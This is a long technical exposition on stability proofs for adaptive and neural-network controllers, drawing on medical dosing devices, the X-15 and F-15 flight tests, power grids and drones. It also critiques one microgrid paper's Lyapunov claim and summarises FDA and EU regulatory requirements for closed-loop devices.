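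One alternative is to assess agitation automatically. According to R&D World's *One step closer to automated ICU sedation*, algorithms from Georgia Tech and the Northeast Georgia Medical Center agreed with hospital staff's assessments 92% of the time. This figure measures the sensor's accuracy, and a controller that used the sensor would still need its own tests. In *Optimal adaptive control of drug dosing using integral reinforcement learning*, Padmanabhan, Meskin and Haddad propose learning the propofol dose that is optimal for a chosen performance measure. If that measure relies on an unreliable sedation signal, better optimisation will not correct the signal.

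### What has reached routine use

Target-controlled infusion, the automation that anaesthetists use routinely, has no EEG feedback. The anaesthetist chooses a drug concentration, and software calculates the infusion from a population model and drives the pump. Billard dates the first such devices for propofol to 1996. By 2015 they had European approval and were in clinical use worldwide except in North America, where they still lacked FDA approval. Their clearest benefit was a lower workload for the same quality of control.

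Closed-loop delivery has made slower progress. In *A Review of Modern Control Strategies for Clinical Evaluation of Propofol Anesthesia* (2017), Ilyas, Butt and colleagues describe PID controllers tested against data from dozens of patients, but say that much work is still needed to show safety and efficacy. In *Advances in pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic modeling for anesthesia, 1987–2024* (February 2026), Tulbah and Aljamaan still treated individualised closed-loop delivery as a goal for future research. They reviewed 33 modelling studies, many of them adapting earlier models to children, obese patients or the critically ill. A controller proved safe for one population model therefore needs to be checked again before it is used on a different group.

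### Fluid resuscitation

Patients who lose blood need fluid quickly, but too much causes harm, and the pump can again only add fluid, not remove it. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* (Gholami, Haddad and colleagues, 2021) describes an adaptive controller based on a compartmental model. It regulates stroke volume variation, which is how much the heart's output per beat changes over a breathing cycle. This variation tends to fall as the circulation fills.

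Researchers tested the controller in nine experiments on five dogs of different weights, some with uncontrolled bleeding. It brought stroke volume variation to the value the clinician had set. The review gives no error figures. Three of its four authors hold stock or options in Autonomous Healthcare, which has applied for a patent on a closed-loop resuscitation system.

The human evidence that Gholami and colleagues cite comes from systems designed by trial and error, without a Lyapunov proof:

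| System | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support for burns, guided by urine output | 39 patients | Less fluid in total, and more patients met hourly urine goals |
| PID control for burns, guided by urine output | Sheep | Less variation than manual treatment |
| Automatic fluid doses guided by blood-flow measurements | Bleeding pigs, then a pilot study in people | In pigs, higher cardiac output for body size than under anaesthesiologists |

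The burns system was only semi-automated, so its results also provide little evidence of how a pump would perform on its own. Another adaptive design, which gives a test dose and then fits its model to the response, had been tested only on 30 simulated patients.

The weakest assumption for adaptive fluid control is that the patient changes slowly. During steady bleeding of 50 ml per minute, a controller learns to supply about 50 ml per minute more than usual. If the surgeon closes the vessel, each minute the controller takes to adjust can add as much as 50 ml of unneeded fluid. In the Lyapunov proof, the sudden change restarts the argument from a higher value of the Lyapunov function V. Gholami and colleagues want such systems to alert a clinician to take over whenever the patient does not respond as expected.

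### Muscle stimulation and exoskeletons

Electrical stimulation can make a paralysed or weak muscle contract, for example to straighten the knee. A muscle can only pull, so its input is also non-negative, and gravity or an opposing muscle has to return the limb. Unlike a drug, stimulation stops acting almost as soon as the current stops, which makes early experiments on volunteers easier to justify.

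Fatigue is the weakest assumption here. A tiring muscle produces less force from the same current, so the parameter θ in the adaptive proof drifts, and dV/dt gains the extra term −(θ̂ − θ)(dθ/dt)/γ. If the estimation error never exceeds W and θ changes no faster than ρ, then

dV/dt ≤ −ke² + Wρ/γ,

and the root-mean-square tracking error is eventually at most √(Wρ/(γk)). Faster learning tightens this bound, but muscle force lags behind the current, which limits how fast the controller can safely learn.

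Adaptation also cannot overcome the limit on tolerable current. Suppose force is proportional to current, and holding the leg at some angle takes 40% of the limit when the muscle is fresh. Once fatigue has cut the force per unit of current below 40% of its initial value, stimulation alone cannot hold the leg there. A motorised exoskeleton can supply the missing torque and push in both directions. The wearer's own movements then become the main disturbance, and a proof has to assume a limit on their strength.

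## Aircraft, power grids and robots

Engineers have flown adaptive controllers since the late 1950s, only some of them with a stability proof. The flight records, which include a fatal accident, are more detailed than those of any medical trial described so far.

### The X-15's gain changer

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that climbed out of the atmosphere and glided back within about twelve minutes. Its control surfaces were powerful in dense air but almost useless at the top of the climb. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the MH-96, the controller that compensated for this change on the third of the three aircraft. The MH-96 compared the rotation rate the pilot had commanded with the actual rate and multiplied the difference by a gain. It raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted it to keep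 the oscillation below a preset size.

This rule had no stability proof, but it needed little aerodynamic data and worked well on most of its 65 flights. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere because its higher gain damped oscillations early in re-entry.

The rule depended on detecting the oscillation, and two things could hide it. Play in the mechanical linkage kept small oscillations from reaching the control surfaces, so the gain could stay at its maximum as the air became denser. Large commands saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. The surfaces could move no faster than 26° per second, so moving one from 10° to −10° took at least 0.77 seconds, more than twice the time constant of the roll response the controller was meant to produce. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and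 on two flights the demand in pitch briefly left no capacity for roll control.

### The accident of November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight that killed Major Michael Adams on 15 November 1967. One minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, the pitch and roll dampers disengaged, and the aircraft drifted in yaw. Adams had switched his main attitude display to a rarely used mode, and he probably misread it after taking manual control of the thrusters. Ground control kept telling him he was on course.

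The aircraft entered a spin at 10:34:01. It came out of the spin 29 seconds later in an inverted dive, and seven seconds after that the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control. They also judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise traces the loss to electrical, control and instrument failures that affected the pilot's decisions. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy,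 Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

### Would a Lyapunov-based design have saved it?

In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tested this in simulation in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They built a nonlinear model of the aircraft and a model of the MH-96, and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface after 80 seconds. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, rolled rapidly and dived with the MH-96, but completed the flight with a Lyapunov-based adaptive controller.

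The new controller adds learned corrections to a conventional one. It models the faulty actuators as Λ sat(δ), where δ is the command, sat cuts it off at a known limit, and Λ is the unknown fraction of effectiveness that remains. The learning rule requires only the sign of Λ. When a control surface reaches its limit, the controller calculates the part of the tracking error caused by the limit, subtracts it, and learns only from the rest. Without this subtraction, the weights would keep growing in response to an error that no command could remove.

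The simulation is too limited to support Dydek and colleagues' conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. Its actuators have lags and position limits, but the description mentions neither the rate limit nor the play in the linkage, the two hardware faults that NASA associated with excessive gain. The stability analysis linearises the dynamics around the planned trajectory, which the real aircraft had left long before it broke up. The simulated pilot is a simple control loop that follows the planned path, whereas Adams was probably misreading his display. The assumed 80% loss lasts for the rest of the flight, but the real electrical disturbance ended before the spin.

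The comparison does show that the newer design tolerates a severe loss of effectiveness that the MH-96, as modelled, does not. The same team's follow-up, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), describes the controller as Lyapunov-based, with scheduled gains and an allowance for limits on how far the actuators can move.

### Neural networks on an F-15

In 2006 NASA began flying a neural adaptive controller with a Lyapunov proof on a heavily modified F-15. The aircraft's conventional controller made it follow a reference model with good handling, and a small neural network added corrections to the pitch, roll and yaw commands. Each correction was a weighted sum of 6 to 10 inputs, and the learning rule updated the weights 80 times a second. Burken, Hanson and colleagues write in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*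 that the proof guaranteed that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports tests in which software froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching moment and a strong roll. Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. The table gives their ratings for precise tracking. Both pilots gave a 2 with no failure.

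| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | Pitch 4, roll 7 |
| 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 7 |
| 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 4 |

Pilot B's two ratings of 7 came from pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's response and sustain the motion they are meant to stop. Burken and colleagues report average ratings for the trim position of 4 without adaptation and 5 with it, but say that more data would be needed. Their table shows that these averages come from only three and two ratings, respectively.

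Pilot A's first rating improved from 5 to 3 without help from the network, because he learned to fly the damaged aircraft. He also reported that adaptation made the aircraft less sluggish. The unwanted roll from a pitch command was about 30% smaller with his final weights.

### An oscillation that the theorem allows

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll problem mainly to one weight, which fed roll signals into the pitch command. In a linear model of the aircraft, changing a second weight from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 restored a normal roll response. The learning rule never made that change because the roll errors stayed within its dead zones, even while the aircraft oscillated. Engineers had set the dead-zone thresholds 20% above the errors they saw in simulations of a healthy aircraft.

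All of this is consistent with the proof. The theorem guarantees only that the error stays bounded, and an oscillation inside the dead zone is bounded. The theorem also treats the pilot's command as an outside signal, but a pilot in formation watches the other aircraft and reacts to it. The pilot is therefore a second feedback controller, and the Lyapunov function V does not include his delay or his learning process.

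Burken and colleagues found a second fault in the design. One of the network's inputs was the output of the conventional error controller, and the learning signal came from the same error. Suppose that both equal e. The learning rule, which includes the e-modification leak described earlier, then becomes

dW/dt = −G(e² + L|e|W),

where G is the learning rate and L the strength of the leak. The weight W moves towards −|e|/L, so a larger oscillation lets the weight grow larger. The aircraft also had a delay of four to five computer cycles, or 50 to 63 milliseconds, between the network and the flight computer. Delay produced errors that the network could not remove, the errors increased the weight, and the resulting high gain caused oscillations that increased it further. Parameter drift led to instability in the same way in an earlier section.

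The redesigned controller dropped that input, used a single dead zone for each axis, learned more slowly and let its weights decay. Burken and colleagues report that it performed significantly better after control-surface failures than either the first network or a controller with no adaptation.

The F-15 also carried two small wings near its nose, called canards, that software could move to make the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the gain margin, which is how far the loop's gain can change before stability is lost. Without adaptation, the mildest simulated failure left a margin of 5.3 decibels, enough to survive a 46% drop in gain. The most severe left 0.6 decibels, enough for only a 7% drop. Adaptation improved the margins in the cases flown with it, but the weights kept changing as the pilot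 manoeuvred. The learning rule responds only to tracking error, so good tracking can leave a small margin uncorrected.

### Certifying a controller that learns in flight

The safety of the F-15 tests did not depend on the Lyapunov proof. The network ran on a separate research processor, and the flight-critical computers enforced limits and safety monitors. Engineers capped the network's weights, tested each destabilising failure in flight without adaptation before engaging the network, and increased the severity of the failures in steps.

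Certification for routine service would need a safety case that either works without these precautions or makes them permanent. The usual evidence for a flight controller includes gain and phase margins, which assume a control loop that doesn't change with time. Bosworth could measure margins on the F-15, but each measurement applies to the weights during that manoeuvre, and later learning can change them. A Lyapunov bound covers changing weights, but it gives no margin and often no useful number.

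Regulators have so far concentrated on networks that stop learning before approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning does not cover learning in service, and the FAA's 2024 AI roadmap separates "learned" systems from "learning" ones. Engineers can at least check a frozen network with the verification methods described earlier, although the quadrotor benchmark in the 2026 competition had only six state variables. Actuator failures are a main reason for wanting adaptation in an aircraft, but MIT's *Certified Learning for Control* still lists robustness to them as an open question.

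Simpler adaptive systems have come closer to operational use. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes one that uses ideas from the X-15 and was chosen for the agency's Space Launch System rocket. NASA tried this system on an F/A-18, along with several model-reference adaptive controllers. The rocket's system changes one overall gain between fixed limits, so engineers can examine the loop at both extremes, which is impossible for a network with many free weights.

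### Power grids: stability from the shape of the response

In power-grid frequency control, a suitable neural network architecture guarantees stability before any training. When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Batteries and solar inverters can supply more power within a fraction of a second. A neural network at each connection point, or bus, can learn how much to supply at each frequency.

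Let ωᵢ be the frequency deviation at bus i and θᵢ its voltage angle, so that dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ. The power balance is

Mᵢ dωᵢ/dt = pᵢ − Dᵢωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ).

Here Mᵢ is the inertia, pᵢ the local surplus of power, Dᵢ > 0 the natural damping, and Bᵢⱼ the strength of the line to bus j. The network's output uᵢ is the power it withdraws, so it is negative when the frequency is low. After a disturbance, suppose that the grid can settle at a common deviation ω̄, with angle differences δ̄ᵢⱼ. Write δᵢⱼ = θᵢ − θⱼ, and let V be the sum of a kinetic and a potential energy:

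V = ½ Σᵢ Mᵢ(ωᵢ − ω̄)² + Σ Bᵢⱼ[cos δ̄ᵢⱼ − cos δᵢⱼ − (δᵢⱼ − δ̄ᵢⱼ) sin δ̄ᵢⱼ],

where the second sum runs over the lines. When V is differentiated, every term for power flowing along a line appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. This leaves

dV/dt = −Σᵢ Dᵢ(ωᵢ − ω̄)² − Σᵢ (ωᵢ − ω̄)(uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω̄)).

If uᵢ never decreases as frequency rises, the two factors in the last product never have opposite signs, so V cannot rise. LaSalle's principle then gives convergence from nearby states. A network is *monotone* in this sense if it adds up increasing functions with positive coefficients, such as e^w for each trainable weight w. The proof then holds for any w that training produces. It also holds under power limits, because clipping the output of a monotone function leaves it monotone.

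Training can still improve performance. Suppose that a grid has D = 1 and a nominal frequency of 50 Hz, with power measured as a fraction of the grid's capacity, and that it loses 10% of its power. With a conventional linear response of slope 20, the frequency settles 0.24 Hz below nominal. A learned response with a slope of 5 for deviations up to 0.1 Hz and 50 beyond that limits the drop to 0.19 Hz with almost the same extra power. For a loss of 1%, the learned response uses 12% less power, but the frequency drops by 0.08 Hz instead of 0.02 Hz. In both cases the frequency settles below 50 Hz, and a slower controller has to restore it.

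The proof assumes that voltages stay constant, that the final angle differences are below 90°, and that lines have no resistance, which would add terms that do not cancel. It also assumes that each inverter acts immediately on the frequency at its own bus. With an inertia of M = 10 seconds and a delay τ, a single bus behaves roughly like the delayed loop analysed earlier and is stable only if (slope/M)τ < π/2. The delay must therefore be below 0.31 seconds for a slope of 50 and below 0.03 seconds for a slope of 500. Both slopes meet the conditions of the monotone proof, so training a controller for a real inverter also requires an upper limit on the slope. Researchers have tested these controllers mostly in simulation, where such delays are easy to leave out.

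### Drones and other robots

A drone's motion follows Newton's laws, and most of the uncertainty comes from the air. Near the ground, for example, the rotors' downwash pushes the drone upwards. A network can learn this force from test flights, and the controller can subtract it.

Let f be the true extra force, f̂ the network's estimate, and p̃ the position error along one axis. Define s = dp̃/dt + λp̃. With the usual tracking controller and the estimate subtracted, the closed loop is

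m ds/dt = −ks + f − f̂.

If |f − f̂| ≤ ε, then V = ½ms² falls whenever |s| > ε/k, and the position error eventually stays within ε/(λk). This bound is proportional to the learning error. With k = 4 newtons per metre per second and λ = 2 per second, an uncorrected force of 2 newtons allows a position error of up to 25 cm, and a network accurate to 0.3 newtons reduces this to about 4 cm. The bound holds at every instant because the network is fixed during the flight. If its weights kept adapting, the bound would need the extra term for weight error. The bound applies only at heights and speeds where the learning error has been shown to stay within ε.

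The force near the ground depends on the thrust, which the controller is trying to calculate. The controller therefore has to solve u = v − f̂(x, u), where v is the command before the correction. Repeated substitution converges if f̂ changes by less than one newton for each newton of thrust, and engineers can enforce this by limiting the norms of the network's weight matrices. De Farias and Bessa's insulin controller fails the corresponding condition because its "disturbance" changes one for one with the command, so the equation generally has no solution.

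Robots usually follow a moving path instead of settling at a point. Dawson and colleagues describe a certificate for this called a *contraction metric*, a measure of distance under which neighbouring trajectories always move closer together. The tracking error is then at most R e^(−λt) times its starting value, where λ is now the rate of contraction and R depends on how unevenly the metric M weights different directions. If M's largest eigenvalue is nine times its smallest, R = 3, so a 10 cm error may grow to 30 cm before it shrinks. Under a bounded disturbance, the final error is proportional to the disturbance, as in the drone example. The applications of learned certificates in Dawson and colleagues' survey include quadrotor flight through propeller wash, stable walking under uncertain parameters, and collision avoidance among more than 1,000 agents.

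Contact is harder to learn than airflow because the force changes almost instantly when a foot touches the ground. If the force jumps by 200 newtons, any continuous network must be wrong by at least 100 newtons on one side of the jump, however much data it is trained on. This makes the worst-case error bound useless, so a proof has to treat the phases before and after contact separately.

### What the quality of the model means for patients

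| Plant | Known from physics | Main uncertainty | How engineers can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Power balance at every bus | Resistance, voltage changes, delays | Recordings from the grid |
| Aircraft | Laws of motion, direction of each surface's effect | Forces after damage, the pilot's reactions | Wind tunnels, simulated failures in flight |
| Drone | Laws of motion | Airflow near surfaces, contact | Many cheap test flights |
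| Patient | Conservation of the drug, direction of its effect | Absorption, sensitivity, meals or surgery | Limited tests within safe doses |

In the first three rows, learning mostly corrects an equation whose form is already known. A model of a patient is uncertain in its form as well as its parameters, and nobody may push a patient to the edge of the safe region to measure the error there. It therefore makes sense to base medical proofs on facts that hold for every patient, such as the limit on the total amount of propofol in the body.

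The direction of a drug's effect is also known, but knowing it doesn't provide the same guarantee for patients as for the grid. An inverter acts directly on the frequency it measures, whereas insulin acts on glucose only after a long lag, which limits how strongly any controller can respond. A monotone insulin network would therefore need a limit on its slope, set by the patients who respond most slowly to insulin and those most sensitive to it.

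Patients react to their treatment, as the F-15's pilots reacted to the network. A patient who feels their glucose falling may eat sugar, and the controller may then respond to the rise with more insulin. A trial with meals on a fixed schedule would not capture this second feedback loop.

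## Judging a stability claim and presenting it to a regulator

A manufacturer who submits a Lyapunov proof as evidence of safety has to convince an assessor who did not design the controller. The assessor can save time by answering the questions that need only the printed formulas before those that need data or hardware. An answer in the right-hand column should stop the review, because the proof can't count as evidence until someone repairs it. The device may still be safe, but other evidence would have to show it.

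| Question, in order | Answer that should stop the review |
|---|---|
| Is V a function of the state, zero at the target and positive elsewhere? | V depends on past errors, or omits part of the state, such as weights that keep changing |
| Does dV/dt have a proven bound at every state in the region? | The evidence is a set of tested points, a low training loss or a simulation |
| Which plant model does the proof use, and who validated it? | Nobody has compared the model with data that its developers had not used |
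| Does the region cover realistic starting states? | Intended patients can start outside it, and the device would still switch on |
| Does the proof include disturbances, delay, sampling and actuator limits? | One is missing, and no calculation bounds its effect |
| Is the verified controller the deployed one? | Someone retrained, compressed or edited it after the check |
| What happens when the state leaves the region? | The device cannot detect this, or its fallback fails from those states |

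A valid stability claim can still be useless. An anaesthesia controller that takes over while the patient is awake starts at a BIS near 100, so a guarantee certified only for a BIS of 40 to 60 does not cover its starting state. An ultimate bound can also be too loose to keep a patient safe.

### A microgrid controller under review

A microgrid is a small local grid with its own generators. Abo-Elkhair, Abu-Elanien and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing PI control in microgrids using machine-learning techniques*, start from a conventional PI controller, which multiplies the error e by a gain K_p and the accumulated error by a gain K_i. A neural network then adjusts both gains. One version learns from examples of good gains, and the other uses reinforcement learning. In simulation, the two versions cut voltage distortion from 16.99% to 0.58% and 0.43%, and settling time from 3.2 seconds to 0.8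 and 0.6. The paper also claims the first comprehensive stability analysis of this kind of control, with the candidate function

V = xᵀPx + ½∫₀ᵗ e(τ)ᵀQe(τ) dτ,

where P and Q are positive definite.

The integral adds up all past errors, so V is not a function of the state. For example, in the loop dx/dt = −x with e = x and P = Q = 1, as x approaches the target, V approaches 0.25 if the trajectory started at x = 1 and 1 if it started at x = 2. V therefore has no fixed value at the target, and its sublevel sets do not describe regions of states. Massera's integral avoids this because it runs over the future path, which depends only on the current state.

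This mistake can easily be repaired by dropping the integral. The integral can only grow, so if V fell at every state, xᵀPx would fall at least as fast and would be a valid Lyapunov function by itself. Including the integral only makes the test harder to pass. With Q = 6 in the example, V rises at the rate x² even though the loop is stable.

The reinforcement learning version has a second problem, which dropping the integral does not solve. The paper reports that this controller keeps learning in use, and that its settling time after a fault fell from 2.1 to 1.3 seconds over twenty faults. Its weights are therefore part of the loop's state, but the published analysis has no term for them.

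### Four operating regions and a missing matrix

The evidence that V falls is a table with one entry per controller for each of four operating regions. Each entry is labelled a "max eigenvalue" of dV/dt, and all are negative. But dV/dt is a single number at each state, so it has no eigenvalues. The entries are presumably eigenvalues of the matrix that defines dV/dt in a linearised model. If so, a negative value proves stability close to one operating point with the gains held fixed there, but doesn't establish how far from that point the state can start and still return to it.

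Abo-Elkhair and colleagues do not give P or Q, so nobody can recompute the entries. Their sizes mean little without P, because doubling P and Q doubles every eigenvalue without changing the controller. The regions also have gaps. They cover loads of 20–40%, 80–100% and 120–150% of the rated value, plus an unspecified fault, so a microgrid running at 60% load is in none of them. (A separate eigenvalue analysis does include 50% load.)

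The fault entry in the Lyapunov table deserves the closest look because it lists the plain PI controller as stable, with an eigenvalue of −0.24. In a later simulation, the same controller suffers "complete failure" when the wind and fuel-cell sources drop out together. Either the two faults differ and the table omits the fault that matters most, or they are the same and the analysis classified a failing controller as stable.

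The damping ratios and overshoot reported for the plain PI controller are also hard to reconcile. One table gives a damping ratio of 0.095 at full load, and another gives 0.38 without stating the load. In a second-order loop, those ratios would produce overshoots of 74% and 28%, but the reported overshoot is 15.2%.

### The rest of the microgrid review

The paper describes tests on a real-time simulator connected to 10 kW power converters. It gives their length as 100 hours in one place and over 1,000 in another. But the conclusion lists "exclusive reliance on simulation-based validation" as the main limitation and leaves hardware tests to future work. An assessor would need the test records before accepting either account.

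The equations behind V omit actuator limits, which matter in the double outage. The three sources supply 1,000 kW in total, and the outage removes 500 kW. The reinforcement learning version reportedly keeps the full load running, which no controller can do unless something else supplies the missing power. The microgrid's 200 kWh battery could cover 500 kW for at most 24 minutes, but the paper does not explain where the power comes from.

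Abo-Elkhair and colleagues treat delay better, although their evidence is experimental. They inserted delays at the sensors, communication links, processors and actuators. With a communication delay of 5 milliseconds, the reinforcement learning version settled in 0.95 seconds and the other version in 1.65 seconds. They also ran 1,000 simulations with parameters varied by up to 20%. These tests support the controllers' robustness, but they cannot make the Lyapunov table a proof.

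The paper also leaves unclear which controller its analysis describes. The text gives the first network one hidden layer of 10 neurons, while a table gives it two, with 10 and 8 neurons. The paper proposes compressed versions for small processors. Compression raises distortion only from 0.58% to 0.62%, but the compressed network is a different function and needs its own stability check.

If the processor misses a deadline, control returns to the plain PI controller. This is a sensible precaution in ordinary operation, but during the double outage the system would fall back on the PI controller, which failed that test.

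The Lyapunov claim therefore fails from the start, but the paper provides a broad set of simulations and some sound engineering precautions. Its conclusion also claims less than its abstract, and describes the work as an early-stage contribution that is not ready for deployment.

### A proof that the gain limits would allow

One of those precautions, the firmware limit that keeps K_p within 30% of its base value and K_i within 20%, could support a stability proof. Because the limit holds whatever the network outputs, an engineer can look for a single Lyapunov function V that decreases for every permitted pair of gains, without analyzing the network.

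Take the plant dy/dt = −y + u with u = −K_p y − K_i z, where z is the accumulated error, so dz/dt = y. Let both base gains be 2, so K_p lies between 1.4 and 2.6 and K_i between 1.6 and 2.4. For V = y² + yz + 3.5z²,

dV/dt = −(1 + 2K_p)y² + (6 − K_p − 2K_i)yz − K_i z².

At any given state, this expression is linear in the gains, so its largest value occurs at one of the four corners of the permitted range. With K_p = 1.4 and K_i = 1.6, it equals −3.8y² + 1.4yz − 1.6z², which is negative at every state except the target. The same is true at the other three corners. The loop is therefore stable for any network and any learning rule, even if the gains change at every instant, and V needs no term for the weights.

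A real microgrid has many more states, and losing a generator changes its dynamics, so a single Lyapunov function V may not exist for the whole range. Narrower gain limits make V easier to find but restrict what the controller can learn.

### What the FDA asks of closed-loop devices

The FDA's September 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control devices covers insulin systems, automated anaesthesia, ventilators and pumps that regulate blood pressure, among others. Its recommendations are not binding, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA accepts that analytical methods can sometimes support a submission on stability and robustness. A manufacturer who uses one should:

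- describe the method and why it suits the process, with gain and phase margins for linear processes as the example;
- explain how it applies to the particular device;
- state its limits in predicting clinical performance, including the effect of simplifying assumptions;
- explain how safety mechanisms and fallback modes make up for those limits.

A Lyapunov proof fits this part of the guidance well, although the guidance does not mention Lyapunov functions. The last item takes the most work because each assumption in the proof needs a matching safeguard. If a proof for an insulin device assumes meals of at most 80 g of carbohydrate, the submission has to describe what the device does after a meal of 120 g.

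The proof must also be stated in clinical terms. The FDA expects performance specifications such as settling time, overshoot and steady-state deviation, but asymptotic stability alone does not bound any of them. An exponential bound limits the settling time, a sublevel set limits the overshoot, and an ultimate bound limits the steady-state deviation. For the toy glucose loop, the quadratic V found earlier implies that the deviation falls below 5% of its starting size within about 20 units of scaled time.

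The FDA says that the patient model used to design a controller will generally differ from the one used to evaluate it. The design model may capture only the basic response to the therapy, while the evaluation model may add other organs, clinical events and a wider range of responses. Manufacturers should assess how well each model predicts what it is meant to predict, and validate it against independent data not used to develop it. A Lyapunov proof will usually use the design model, because verification takes much more computation as states are added. Singh and colleagues, for example, tested a three-state insulin controller on a 13-state simulator.

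Engineers can learn more from the detailed simulations by computing V along every run, as a run-time monitor does. If V rises unexpectedly, one of the proof's bounds is too small, even if the simulated patient came to no harm.

### Fallback modes, sensors and machine learning

A fallback mode is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally. The FDA recommends that devices detect unsafe conditions, that the fallback never hinder a user who takes over, and that designers allow for the user's reaction time. In one example, when a drug pump's sensor disconnects, the pump alerts the user and continues at a predetermined rate. For a Lyapunov claim, the fallback needs its own analysis, starting from the states at which the main controller hands over to it.

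Other recommended features can enforce a proof's assumptions. Entrance criteria can prevent automation from starting until the device's estimate of the patient's state is safely inside the certified region. Dose constraints can limit the total amount of drug delivered, including drug the body has not yet responded to.

The FDA's final guidance on physiologic closed-loop control gives sensor faults more attention than the 2021 draft did. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that the agency added calibration drift to the list of risks after a request from GE, and sensor failure after a request from Medtronic. A monitor that computes the Lyapunov function V from the drifting sensor would miss the drift.

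The FDA states that the guidance is not intended to provide specific recommendations on machine learning. It advises manufacturers to discuss the design and test plan of a learned controller through its Q-Submission process, which provides feedback before an application. It does recommend that the application describe the model's architecture and training, how the developers divided the data, and how well those data represent the intended patients. So there is no standard stability test for a learned controller, and a manufacturer can propose its own.

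The guidance relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing physiologic closed-loop controllers. The standard covers the device's response specifications, fallback modes, alarms, disturbance analysis and data logging. The FDA cites edition 1.2, from July 2020, and refers manufacturers to its standards database for the current edition. Following the standard does not prove stability, but the disturbance analysis can supply the bounds that a Lyapunov proof needs, and the logs let engineers check later whether those bounds held in use.

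The 2023 guidance also predates a change in the US quality-system rule, which has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485:2016 since 2 February 2026. The FDA tells manufacturers to check the current requirements.

### Changing a learning device after approval

Retraining a controller voids its certificate, and a new marketing application for every update would be slow. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which lets it authorise later changes as part of the original application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The agency issued its final guidance in December 2024 and a further version in August 2025. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating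 and implementing them, and their expected impact. Some changes still require a new application, and the August version explains which (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

A Lyapunov check would make a good release test within such a plan. The plan could permit new weights in the same network if a verifier proves the same conditions for the same patients, starting states and disturbances. V could also change, as long as its new sublevel set still contains the original starting region. The manufacturer would then repeat the detailed simulations, because an update could pass the check and still control glucose less well.

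This arrangement suits a controller that engineers retrain every few months. An insulin controller that adjusts its weights after each reading changes 288 times a day, and nobody can validate each change separately. It makes more sense to treat the learning rule as part of the original device and prove stability for all the weights the rule can produce. Projection or fixed gain limits make the range of possible weights explicit. The update plan would then cover changes to the learning rule or to those limits.

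### The European dates

In the European Union, AI-enabled medical devices will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as the existing device regulations. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this duty. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, reports that the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives the new date for the duty as 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

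Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for AI in products under the Act's Annex I, Section A, which still includes medical devices. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. FEDIL includes critical infrastructure in that group, so the requirements could apply to a learned grid controller eight months before they apply to an insulin pump.

The amending law treated machinery differently, moving it to Section B, where only certain provisions of the Act apply directly (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*). The device industry had wanted to comply through the medical regulations alone, and MedTech Europe (2026) objected to the parallel obligations when negotiators reached their agreement in May.

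FEDIL's list of duties for stand-alone systems includes risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight and accuracy. A Lyapunov proof could be part of the technical documentation, but it would not meet any of the other duties by itself.

### The place of a proof in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a device is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. In its guidance, the FDA expects some combination of bench, computational, animal and clinical testing. A Lyapunov proof supports one step of the argument, and the other evidence has to show that the proof applies to the patient. The argument for an insulin controller might look like this.

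| Claim | Main evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Within the stated bounds, glucose in the model stays above 70 mg/dL and converges to a stated range | Lyapunov and barrier proofs, checked by a verifier | A state that violates the conditions |
| Real patients, meals and sensors stay within those bounds | Patient data, sensor and pump tests, detailed simulations | A patient whose response lies outside the model's range |
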